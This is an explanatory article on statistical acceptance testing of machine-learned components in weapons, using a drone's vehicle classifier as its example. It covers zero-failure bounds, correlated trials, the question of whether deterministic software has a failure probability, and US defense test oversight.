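# Statistical acceptance testing and reliability demonstration for rare failures of machine-learning components

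## Acceptance tests, failure rates and learned components in weapons

An acceptance test is a set of trials that a buyer runs or watches before deciding whether to accept a product. Reliability demonstration is the part of this work that involves estimating how often the product will fail in use and judging how well a given number of trials supports that estimate. Both are hard when failures are rare, because a test of ordinary length may well produce none. They are harder still when the product contains machine-learned software.

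Suppose an army wants to buy a surveillance drone whose software classifies vehicles as military or civilian. The contract requires the software to misidentify fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military. The test team shows it 1,000 civilian vehicles and counts the errors, perhaps finding none, one or three. An official must then decide, based mostly on that count, whether to accept the drone, reject it or pay for more testing.

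### Terms and the binomial model

A *demand* is one occasion on which the component must act, here one civilian vehicle in view. A *failure* is an outcome the buyer has declared unacceptable beforehand, here the label "military". The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn at random from a stated operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in use.

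A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or square kilometre of operation. If the drone passes 200 civilian vehicles an hour and p is 0.001, it produces 0.2 false military labels an hour, or one every five hours. The same classifier produces one every 500 hours over a desert with two vehicles an hour. The failure rate depends on the traffic as well as on the classifier, so converting between p and the failure rate requires knowing the traffic.

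The *requirement* is the limit the component has to meet, in this case p below 0.001. The *confidence level* describes the method used to compute an upper bound on p from the test results. A 95% confidence level means that, over many repeated tests, bounds computed this way would hold at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular classifier has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement. An acceptance rule needs both, because the requirement alone does not specify how much proof the buyer wants.

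The standard model for such a test is the binomial. It assumes that every trial has the same chance p of failure and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is then

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n trials fail, p^k is the chance that those k all fail, and the last factor is the chance that all the others succeed. With no failures the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n. For a test on 1,000 civilian vehicles it gives these chances:

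| True failure probability | No failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 14% | 27% | 27% | 32% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 15% | 22% | 58% |

A classifier with twice the permitted failure rate would get through 1,000 vehicles without an error about one time in seven. At 95% confidence, a clean run rules out only failure probabilities above roughly 3 in 1,000 (the rule of three: after n clean trials, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n). An official who allows no errors would also often reject a sound product, because a classifier with half the permitted failure rate makes at least one error in 39% of such tests.

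All of this depends on counting trials honestly. Suppose the camera records 30 frames a second and one lorry stays in view for ten seconds. A contractor could present that as 300 correct classifications. But a classifier that gets the first frame right will probably get the next one right too, so the 300 frames provide little more information than a single trial. A less obvious version of this problem arises if the team films every vehicle on one sunny morning from one altitude, because the trials are then neither independent nor representative of the conditions the drone will meet.

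### How a learned component differs from written code

In hand-written software, a programmer states the rule, and a reviewer can read it, compare it with a specification and trace which inputs reach which line. A learned classifier has no such rule to read, because its developers collect labelled examples and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels closely enough. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's rulebook for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems, also distinguishes manually coded logic from logic derived from patterns in training data. The classifier's nearest equivalent to a detailed specification is its training set, a list of cases with no general statement of what makes a lorry civilian.

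This weakens the inferences that testers usually draw between test points. With an artillery shell, testers can use firings at two ranges and the laws of motion to predict much of its behaviour at the ranges between. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that machine-learning components may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts their outputs, and concludes that they need comprehensive testing at the whole-system level. Correct labels at two and four kilometres are some evidence about performance at three, but testers have no theory for calculating how strong that evidence is.

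Retraining is the other difference. A programmer who corrects one branch of a program can often show which other functions the change affects. In a neural network, many inputs share the same parameters, so new examples that fix errors on snow-covered vans may change the labels for vans in summer. The Department of Defense manual also warns that repeated training runs on identical data can yield different models, and it tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to fit different hardware. Strictly, then, 1,000 trials without a failure are evidence only about the version tested. The next version probably has a similar failure probability, but the binomial model doesn't account for that similarity, so anyone who wants to count the old trials has to add an assumption about how alike the versions are.

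Some systems keep learning after delivery. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then avoids brown surfaces, which might be sensible in a forest but harmful on brown terrain elsewhere. For such a system, p can change from one trial to the next, so a test result describes the system only as it was when tested.

### Who tests what in the United States

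American defense programs use three kinds of test. Developmental tests are usually run under controlled conditions while engineers are still designing and correcting the system. Contractors and government test teams each run some of them. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for certain major programs and advises the deciding official on others that the office oversees.

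Operational test agencies plan and run operational tests, in which typical users operate a production-representative system under realistic combat conditions. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office, oversees this testing. It reviews the test plans for programs on its oversight list and sends its own evaluations to the Secretary and to Congress. Officials told CNN, in a report that KTVZ carried, that the office cannot stop a program. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defence gun failed its tests.

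Live-fire tests examine whether a vehicle and its crew withstand real munitions (survivability) or whether a weapon destroys its target (lethality). Congress added them to DOT&E's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). For AI-enabled systems, the manual extends these tests to attacks on the model, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive it.

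For the drone, the tests with enough trials to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 are the least realistic. A developmental team can run 100,000 stored images through the classifier overnight, but an operational test with a real crew, weather and vehicles might provide only a few dozen trials.

### What the 2024 manual and the 2025 guidebook require

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It focuses on supervised learning (training on labelled examples), the method used for the vehicle classifier. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

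Its most concrete requirements concern data. Developers fit the model to a training set and tune it on a validation set from the same population. Developers and testers share a third set. Only the testers hold the fourth, an "independent test dataset", which must share no items with the others and must represent operational conditions. A developer who has seen the test cases can fit the model to them, deliberately or not, and the error count then understates p. The calculations above are therefore valid only if the testers keep those cases secret.

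The independent set is also meant to show whether the model is robust, so it has to include new kinds of example from outside the range of the training data, and it may contain synthetic data. This is a good way to expose weaknesses, but it makes the failure probability in deployment harder to estimate. If testers mix 200 deliberately odd scenes with 800 ordinary ones, the share of errors estimates the failure probability for that mixture, not for the drone's deployment. To estimate the probability in deployment, they would have to weight each kind of scene by its frequency in use, and the manual gives no procedure for this.

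The manual also requires programs to report measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", which do not match the requirement in the example. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, precision is the share of "military" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of military vehicles that the model finds. If a classifier labels all 9,000 military vehicles in a test set correctly and mislabels ten of the 1,000 civilian ones, its accuracy and precision are both 99.9% and its recall is 100%. Its failure probability on civilian vehicles is nonetheless about 1 in 100, ten times the limit. The manual allows additional metrics suited to the mission, and a program with such a limit would need one.

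The manual sets no numerical failure rate or confidence level. Developers repeat training until the model reaches the values in the program's own requirements, and the testers define what counts as an adequate test. A single failure limit for all systems would make little sense, because misidentifying a school bus is more serious than misrouting a spare-parts order. The lack of a requirement to state a confidence level is harder to defend. The manual calls for "robust statistical analysis" and for test data that grow until they cover the operational space "with statistical significance", but two programs with the same failure limit could run tests of very different lengths and both plausibly claim to have complied.

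The 2025 guidebook is written for developmental testers and states that it "is not a directive". Much of its advice concerns coverage. It estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces combine into billions to trillions of possible conditions, and it advises testers to design a series of tests that spans them instead of repeating the same few. Such a series is a good way to find failures, but measuring how often failures will occur requires a random sample of conditions in proportion to use. A program that wants to do both has to plan for both kinds of testing.

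The guidebook acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many high-consequence failures are very rare. It therefore recommends monitoring and further tests after the military has accepted the system, which makes acceptance closer to a provisional licence. It also advises programs to write down their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. Its guidance on test coverage, AI-model metrics and quantified risk gives no numerical failure rate or confidence level, and as guidance it could not bind a program to one.

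### The independent test office since 2025

Because each program sets its own numbers, much depends on whoever checks that a test was long enough and realistic enough. Even in a normal year, the evidence is often thin. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. In ten of its 28 system reports, it lacked the data for a full operational assessment. It found four of 11 systems operationally effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. The drop could be chance. By the binomial formula, if the long-run share were still 53%, a batch of 11 would contain four or fewer effective systems about one time in five.

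On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. Military Times reported that the number of positions had risen to 45 by September 2025, but did not make clear whether this counted authorised posts or filled ones. The office lost two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That loss matters particularly for learned components because DOT&E has yet to extend its 2024 manual to the kinds of AI the manual excludes.

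In his memorandum, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the aim was better "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cited sources who attributed the decision at least partly to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the proposed missile-defence system. A statement in the CNN report denied this and referred to "rooting out redundancies". At a July 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), one senator defended the change as a return to the office's original statutory purpose.

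In *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee operational and live-fire tests. The testing office's staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The evidence of higher risk rests largely on staff testimony, and GAO identified no fielded weapon with a defect that the smaller office had missed. GAO made no formal recommendations.

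The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of this drop does not reflect lost scrutiny, because some programs had finished testing or ended, and DOT&E merged other entries or decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, puts the fall at 251 to 152. Limited oversight of the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and early fielding, may matter more for new technology. As of February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of the route's roughly 110 active efforts, and DOT&E staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

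DOT&E also made test results harder for outsiders to find when it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website on 30 July 2026. A defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had moved to a restricted network (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*), and the department argued that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered unclassified facts into profiles of American weaknesses. The argument has some force, since an enemy could use a table of failures by condition to decide which conditions to create. But the law requires an unclassified version free of dissemination controls, as Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out in a letter of 12 August asking Hegseth to restore the reports. POGO could still open the files by direct link on 17 August and has since published copies.

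## Whether a deterministic component has a failure probability

The binomial model assumes that a component has some probability p of failing on each trial. But a frozen neural network, one whose parameters no longer change, returns the same label every time it is shown the same image, so on any given image it either always fails or never fails. This makes it unclear what it means for the drone's classifier to fail with probability 1 in 1,000. Engineers debated the same question about ordinary software decades ago, and most of their conclusions also apply to neural networks.

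### The objection from determinism

A pump fails at an unpredictable time because its parts wear, and a probability describes how failure times vary across many pumps. One objection to assigning software a failure probability is that it has no such variation. Software does not wear, and its input and internal state together determine its output. On this view, a program is either correct, with a reliability of one, or faulty, with a reliability of zero, and a figure such as 0.999 has no meaning.

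The U.S. National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) reports that some software engineers held this view, while others denied that software can "fail" at all, because nothing in it physically changes when it gives a wrong result. Singpurwalla (1995), in *The failure rate of software*, argued that a program's failure rate generally makes no mathematical sense, and that where it does, the rate is personal and exists only in the engineer's mind.

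A frozen network is close to deterministic and free of wear, but it can still have a failure probability because chance can enter through its inputs. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, traces the confusion on this point to the word "systematic", which engineers apply to failures caused by design faults. These failures are systematic in the sense that a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when the next such input will arrive, so a program's failures in use are as uncertain as a pump's. Similarly, a doorway 1.7 metres high has no moving parts, but it makes sense to ask what share of the people who walk through it will hit their heads.

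### Failure probability as the weight of a failure region

Call the set of inputs on which a component fails its *failure region*. Then p is the total probability that the operational profile gives to that region:

p = Σ Pr(x) × F(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. Pr(x) is the chance that the next demand presents x, and F(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it does not. F(x) is fixed because the component is deterministic, so the only randomness is in which input arrives. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) defines failure probability this way for deterministic programs in general, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does so for learned models in aircraft.

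Suppose the drone could only ever receive five images of civilian vehicles, and its classifier labels the last two "military":

| Image | F(x) | Pr(x) in summer | Pr(x) in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Lorry on a road | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bus in a town | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Tractor under trees | 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Snow-covered van | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| **Failure probability p** | | **0.05** | **0.35** |

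The classifier is seven times as likely to fail in winter, although its parameters are the same in both seasons. The fraction of images that fail, two in five, is not the failure probability in either season. If the drone encountered only cars, lorries and buses, p would be zero even though both faults were still present. A value of p therefore means little without its operational profile, and estimating the profile of a future war is itself a hard problem.

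Even a tiny failure region can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe critical software with a hidden maintenance mode. One particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. Years of failure-free operation at a site where that combination never occurs don't show how reliable the software would be at a site where it occasionally does.

Pai also proves that, for a model with two classes, p equals the generalisation error, which is the expected share of wrong answers on inputs drawn from the profile. The error rate on a properly drawn test set therefore estimates p. The proof assumes that each input has only one correct answer. This holds for the drone's requirement, which covers only civilian vehicles, so "military" is always wrong. The assumption can fail elsewhere, because at long range an army lorry and a farmer's lorry may produce identical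 pixels. In that case, the sum has to run over pairs of image and true class.

The failure probability also depends on what counts as one demand. In Pai's example, a camera on a taxiing aircraft takes 12 images as it approaches a no-entry sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the chance that the software misses the sign is about 5 in 100,000, below the limit of 20 in 100,000. But successive images resemble each other, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose one sign in ten is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, and the network never misses a clean one. The miss rate per image is still 10%, but the software misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai uses the independence assumption only to set requirements and says that verification has to use the correlated images.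 The final test should therefore count missed signs rather than missed images.

### Frequency, belief and freedom from faults

In the formula, p is a long-run frequency, the share of demands on which the component would fail if demands kept arriving from the profile. An assessor's belief about p is a probability distribution over the values p might have. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) illustrates the difference with a coin. A coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and no amount of tossing makes the next toss predictable. An observer may also be unsure what that chance is, and many tosses reduce this second uncertainty.

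People often confuse a component's failure probability p with the assessor's uncertainty about p. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) reports that an expert panel organised for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called software failure "basically a deterministic process" and justified using probability by "our incomplete knowledge" of the variables behind it. Incomplete knowledge is only part of the reason. Complete knowledge of the component would remove the assessor's uncertainty about p, but it would not make p zero or one. In the five-image example, the tester knows exactly where the classifier fails, and p in summer is still 0.05.

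A third question is whether the component has any fault at all. Rushby, and Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, call the probability that it has none the "probability of perfection". Believing that a component is probably fault-free can lead to very different forecasts from believing that p is low. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component has no fault, and thinks that p is 0.01 if it has one. The chance of failure on the next demand is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and the chance of no failure over 1,000 demands is about 90%. A component known to have a p of 0.001 has the same chance of failing on the next demand, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 demands without failure.

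Bertolino and Strigini show how much the difference between having no fault and rarely failing matters over long service. A reactor protection system that faces 60 demands in its lifetime has a 94% chance of meeting them all if p, the probability of failure per demand, is 0.001. An airliner fleet that makes 3.6 million flights has only a 70% chance of avoiding failure, even if p is one in 10 million per flight. In contrast, 90% confidence that the software has no fault supports a 90% chance of avoiding failure over any number of flights. They find such confidence plausible mainly for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for narrow kinds of failure that a proof rules out.

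If the input space is small enough, a tester can check whether a deterministic component ever fails by running every input. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) estimated that a 32-core computer could run a control algorithm on every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, about 134 million inputs, within a day. If the test could recognise every wrong output and found none, p would be zero under every profile. Exhaustive testing is impractical for the drone's classifier, because even for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits. A single mislabelled car, however, is enough to show that the classifier has a fault.

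Suppose the testers draw 3,000 civilian vehicles at random from the profile and the classifier makes no error. What they can conclude depends on which claim they want to make:

| Claim about | Conclusion after 3,000 clean trials | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run frequency | p is below 1 in 1,000 for this profile, at 95% confidence | Nothing beyond independent random draws and reliable detection of errors |
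| Belief about p | A stated probability that p is below 1 in 1,000 | A prior, meaning a belief about p from before the test |
| Freedom from faults | Very little: a classifier with a p of 1 in 100,000 would pass 97% of such tests | Proof, exhaustive testing or a record of similar products |

### Cases that strain the definitions

A battle happens only once, so its failure probability is usually defined as the long-run frequency of failure over many imagined battles of the same kind. That frequency depends on which battles count as the same kind. If half of the drone's deployments are in summer and half in winter, and p is 0.05 in one season and 0.35 in the other, then p over all deployments is 0.20, although no single battle has that value. The tester can report both seasonal figures, and the commander can choose between them by checking for snow.

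An assessor can also assign a degree of belief directly to the component failing in that one battle. The National Research Council describes subjective probability as the usual basis for analysing rare events, but warns that experts tend to be overconfident. A commander can use the resulting number, though two competent assessors may give different ones.

Some faults appear to contradict determinism because the same input data cause a failure on some runs and not on others. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, calls these "Mandelbugs" and distinguishes them from "Bohrbugs", which cause a failure whenever the same known conditions recur. Littlewood notes that failures from Mandelbugs often depend on conditions difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the computer are doing. In an analysis of NASA missions that Roltsch cites,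 Mandelbugs made up 20% to 40% of the faults. About 4.4% of faults were related to ageing, meaning they cause trouble only as running time accumulates.

The Patriot air-defence system had an ageing fault, in which its tracking calculation drifted the longer the system ran, although the software had not worn out. In February 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours, and the drift made it search the wrong place for an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A test that restarted the system before each trial would have missed the fault.

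The formula can handle such a fault if x includes the running time and everything else that affects the output. Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of inputs since the last restart as one input. This works well for software that returns to the same starting state after every demand. For software that runs for weeks, almost every sequence is unique, and they doubt anyone could show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. A drone team could avoid some of this difficulty by restarting the software before each flight, both in the test and in the field.

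Other models, including many text generators, are not deterministic because they choose their output at random from weighted options. For these models, F(x) becomes the probability of failure on input x, and the sum works as before. If the classifier mislabelled the snow-covered van only 20% of the time, that image would add 0.05 to p in winter instead of 0.25. Repeated runs on one image help to estimate its failure probability, but not that of other images.

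Rerunning a frozen classifier on the same inputs adds no evidence about how often it fails. Suppose the testers run 1,000 stored images without an error, run them again and report 2,000 successes. The rule of three would lower the upper bound from 3 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, but the second run could not have come out differently, so it should not change the bound or anyone's belief about p. A trial is a fresh draw from the profile. A draw that happens to repeat an earlier image still counts, because it could have produced one on which the classifier fails.

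Rerunning a test can still reveal hidden state or faulty test equipment. Chu and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated accident cases on the control system of an experimental loop in a test reactor. They found one apparent failure, could not reproduce it, and traced it to the test setup.

### Whether the number is useful

Some engineers accept the definition but doubt that anyone should use it. In a 2020 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, John Spriggs of the British air traffic company NATS wrote that when someone mentions software reliability at a conference, at least one person laughs. Spriggs added that some of the people who say software failure rates can't be quantified also set numerical requirements for software availability. Civil aviation's guidelines for conventional airborne software reflect this doubt. Pai explains that they deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on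 a rigorous development process instead.

Ashmore leaves the argument about wear aside and defends software failure probabilities on practical grounds, using a small fault tree, a diagram that combines component failures into the probability of a system failure. The system fails if component C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with probability 1 in 100,000 and the backup with probability 1 in 100. If analysts assume that the software practically never fails, C accounts for nearly all of the system's failure probability, and they spend their money improving it. But if the software fails 1 time in 100, it and the backup fail together 1 time in 10,000 (assuming independence), ten times as often as C. Even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten would help them spend the money better.

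Leaving software out of the calculation therefore amounts to giving it a failure probability of zero. The National Research Council made the same point and recommended including software failures in reactor risk assessments. It also concluded that assigning probabilities to software failures differs little from assigning them to other rare events, but one committee member, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, did not agree.

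Ashmore concedes that the approach will not suit every piece of software, and that it requires realistic test inputs and an automatic way to check the outputs. To check a drone classifier's outputs, someone has to establish the true class of every vehicle. Thomas argued in the mailing-list exchange (*What do we know about software reliability?*, 2020) that about 200 days of realistic testing could demonstrate a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours at 99% confidence, but that the difficulties grow rapidly from about one in 10,000. Rushby also puts the practical limit of direct measurement at about one in 10,000. The drone's requirement of 1 in 1,000 is within that range, if the testers can obtain enough independent vehicles that resemble those it will meet.

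## How many trials without failure support a claim

Classifying 1,000 vehicles without a failure is not enough to show that the drone's classifier meets its requirement, because a classifier with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass the same test 37% of the time. The binomial formula also gives the number of vehicles that would be enough.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose p sits exactly at the limit in the contract. The chance of n independent trials without failure is then (1 − p)^n, and for any worse component it is smaller. If the buyer accepts a chance of at most α of passing such a component, the test needs enough trials that

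(1 − p)^n ≤ α

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so turns the inequality round, gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, n is about 3/p at 95% confidence, which is the rule of three. The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Solving for p instead of n gives the exact upper bound after n trials without failure, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 1 minus the confidence level.

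| Claim | Clean trials at 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 1 in 10 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| p below 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| p below 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| p below 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| p below 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

Raising confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of trials required, but a failure-rate limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many. Supporting a limit of one failure in a million takes 3 million trials, which would last almost six years at one trial a minute around the clock. If the trials were missile tests, most would also destroy a missile.

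*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same counts at 95% confidence and requires the trials to be independent and drawn from the operating distribution. These counts protect only the buyer, by limiting the chance of accepting a classifier that fails too often. A classifier with half the permitted failure probability would still fail the 2,995-trial test more than three times in four.

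### Failures during the test

If some trials fail, the usual tool is the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability α. With k at zero, this is the zero-failure bound again. For a claim that p is below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, it gives:

| Failures | Trials needed | Observed share of failures |
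|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% |

One failure increases the number of trials needed by more than half, and two failures more than double it. For the drone's limit of 1 in 1,000, a single mislabelled car raises the number of vehicles needed from 2,995 to about 4,740.

For a component to pass, its observed failure rate must be below the limit by a margin that shrinks as the number of trials grows. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use the upper bound on the failure rate to decide whether a buyer should accept a control policy whose workings the vendor keeps secret. They set the limit at 5% and ran 10,000 simulated episodes for each setting. One policy failed in 4.64% of episodes, but they did not certify it because its upper bound was 5.14%. They had raised the confidence level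 for that bound to cover nine noise settings at once.

They also suggest saving effort by extending a test only while a pass still looks feasible. The table does not account for such extensions. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials, extends to 473 after one failure and to 628 after a second. A component with p at exactly 1 in 100 then has three chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to about 9%. Sequential tests use adjusted limits to correct for this.

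### What 95% confidence leaves open

The confidence level is a property of the test method, so it does not determine what share of accepted components are bad. Suppose an army tests 100 classifiers on 299 vehicles each and accepts those that make no errors. Eighty have a p of 1 in 100, which just fails the requirement, and 20 have a p of 1 in 1,000. About four of the bad ones and 15 of the good ones pass, so roughly a fifth of the accepted classifiers are bad. If all 100 were bad, about five would still pass. Estimating the chance that an accepted classifier is good therefore requires knowing or assuming something about the candidates before the test.

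When the limit on p is 5%, it is also easy to confuse 95% confidence with 95% reliability. The two percentages can differ, since a test can show at 99% confidence that a component works at least 80% of the time. The upper bound is also not an estimate of p, which might be 0.9% or 0.0001% after 299 trials without failure. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) points out that an observed rate of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero.

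### Why the normal approximation fails near zero

Many introductory courses teach a simpler interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures and z comes from the normal distribution. With no failures, p̂ and the width of the interval are both zero, so using this interval after ten trials without a failure would lead to the unjustified conclusion that the component never fails.

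After one failure in 299 trials, the normal-approximation formula still gives too low a one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure probability p: 0.88%, while the exact bound is 1.6%. A tester who used the formula to show that p is below 1% would therefore accept a component after either no failures or one. If p is exactly 1%, this happens in about 20% of such tests, although the stated risk of wrongly accepting the component is 5%.

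A formula closely related to this interval is still in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses it to calculate the number of test cases in a proposed method for testing obstacle detection for driverless trains. The report correctly specifies large samples, but when no failures have been observed, the formula gives zero as the required number of test cases. An alternative formula in the same report avoids this problem by using assumed failure probabilities instead of the observed one.

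### A thousand frames of one vehicle

All these counts assume independent trials. Frames of the same vehicle are correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. Statisticians account for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would estimate p as precisely as the correlated ones do.

Suppose a test has n frames in clusters of m, one vehicle to a cluster. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two frames of the same vehicle: 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if every frame of a vehicle has the same outcome. Each frame contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to the number of failures. Each frame also has m − 1 companions in its cluster, and each of them adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of failures is therefore

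n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent frames would give the same expression without the bracket, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same derivation for repeated answers from a language model. For the drone, suppose the testers have 3,000 frames, 30 for each of 100 civilian vehicles, and the classifier makes no error:

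| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Even a mild correlation of 0.1 nearly quadruples the bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers a similar case for chatbots, in which testers write many prompts from each template. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the prompts provide only as much information as 29% as many independent prompts.

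Adding more frames of the same vehicles barely helps. As the number of frames of one vehicle grows, their effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this limit for people's ratings of AI answers. At a ρ of 0.5, a thousand frames of one vehicle count as about two independent trials. But doubling the number of vehicles doubles the effective sample size.

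Sometimes the correlation fades with time, for instance as the drone moves and its view changes. For correlation that decays exponentially over τ frames, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives an effective number of about k/(2τ) trials for k frames. With a τ of 30 frames, or one second, ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second would count as five trials. Correlation caused by the vehicle's paint does not fade, so the formula does not apply to it.

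The effective sample size is an approximation that matches variances, but a claim from a test with no failures depends on the probability of seeing none. The red-team paper therefore favors a beta-binomial model, which draws each cluster's failure probability from a beta distribution. For the 100 vehicles at a ρ of 0.5, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.75%, half the figure in the table, so the simple formula was conservative here.

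The right value of ρ also depends on the quantity being estimated. In an experiment on documents in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating a median and 621 for estimating a 95th percentile. A correlation measured on the classifier's confidence scores may therefore not apply to its failures. The tester cannot estimate ρ for failures from a test with none, because the outcomes do not vary. They have to take ρ from earlier tests in which the classifier failed, or set it to 1 and count each vehicle as one trial.

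The choice of what to count as a trial can strongly affect whether a test gives a definite answer. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether software that finds cars in laser scans kept its share of false detections within a limit when conditions changed, for example from clear weather to rain. They used data from KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives. Of their 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted each frame as a trial, but only five did when they counted each continuous recording as one.

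For a limit of 1 in 100, Patel and Jung needed at least 299 recordings to set the detector's threshold and another 368 to test it at a stricter confidence level. The validation sets contained 150 recordings from nuScenes and 45 from KITTI. Counting recordings rather than frames ignores any new information in later frames, but Patel and Jung treat the recording as the proper unit unless someone shows that the frames are independent. Even the number of recordings may overstate the number of independent trials, since some nuScenes scenes come from the same drive and share its weather.

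### When the assessor only suspects correlation

An assessor may suspect that the trials are related but have no figure for ρ. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out how that suspicion affects a reliability claim. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior consistent with the few beliefs an assessor can justify. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that a trial fails and the probability that a failure is followed by another. The trials are independent if the two probabilities are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher.

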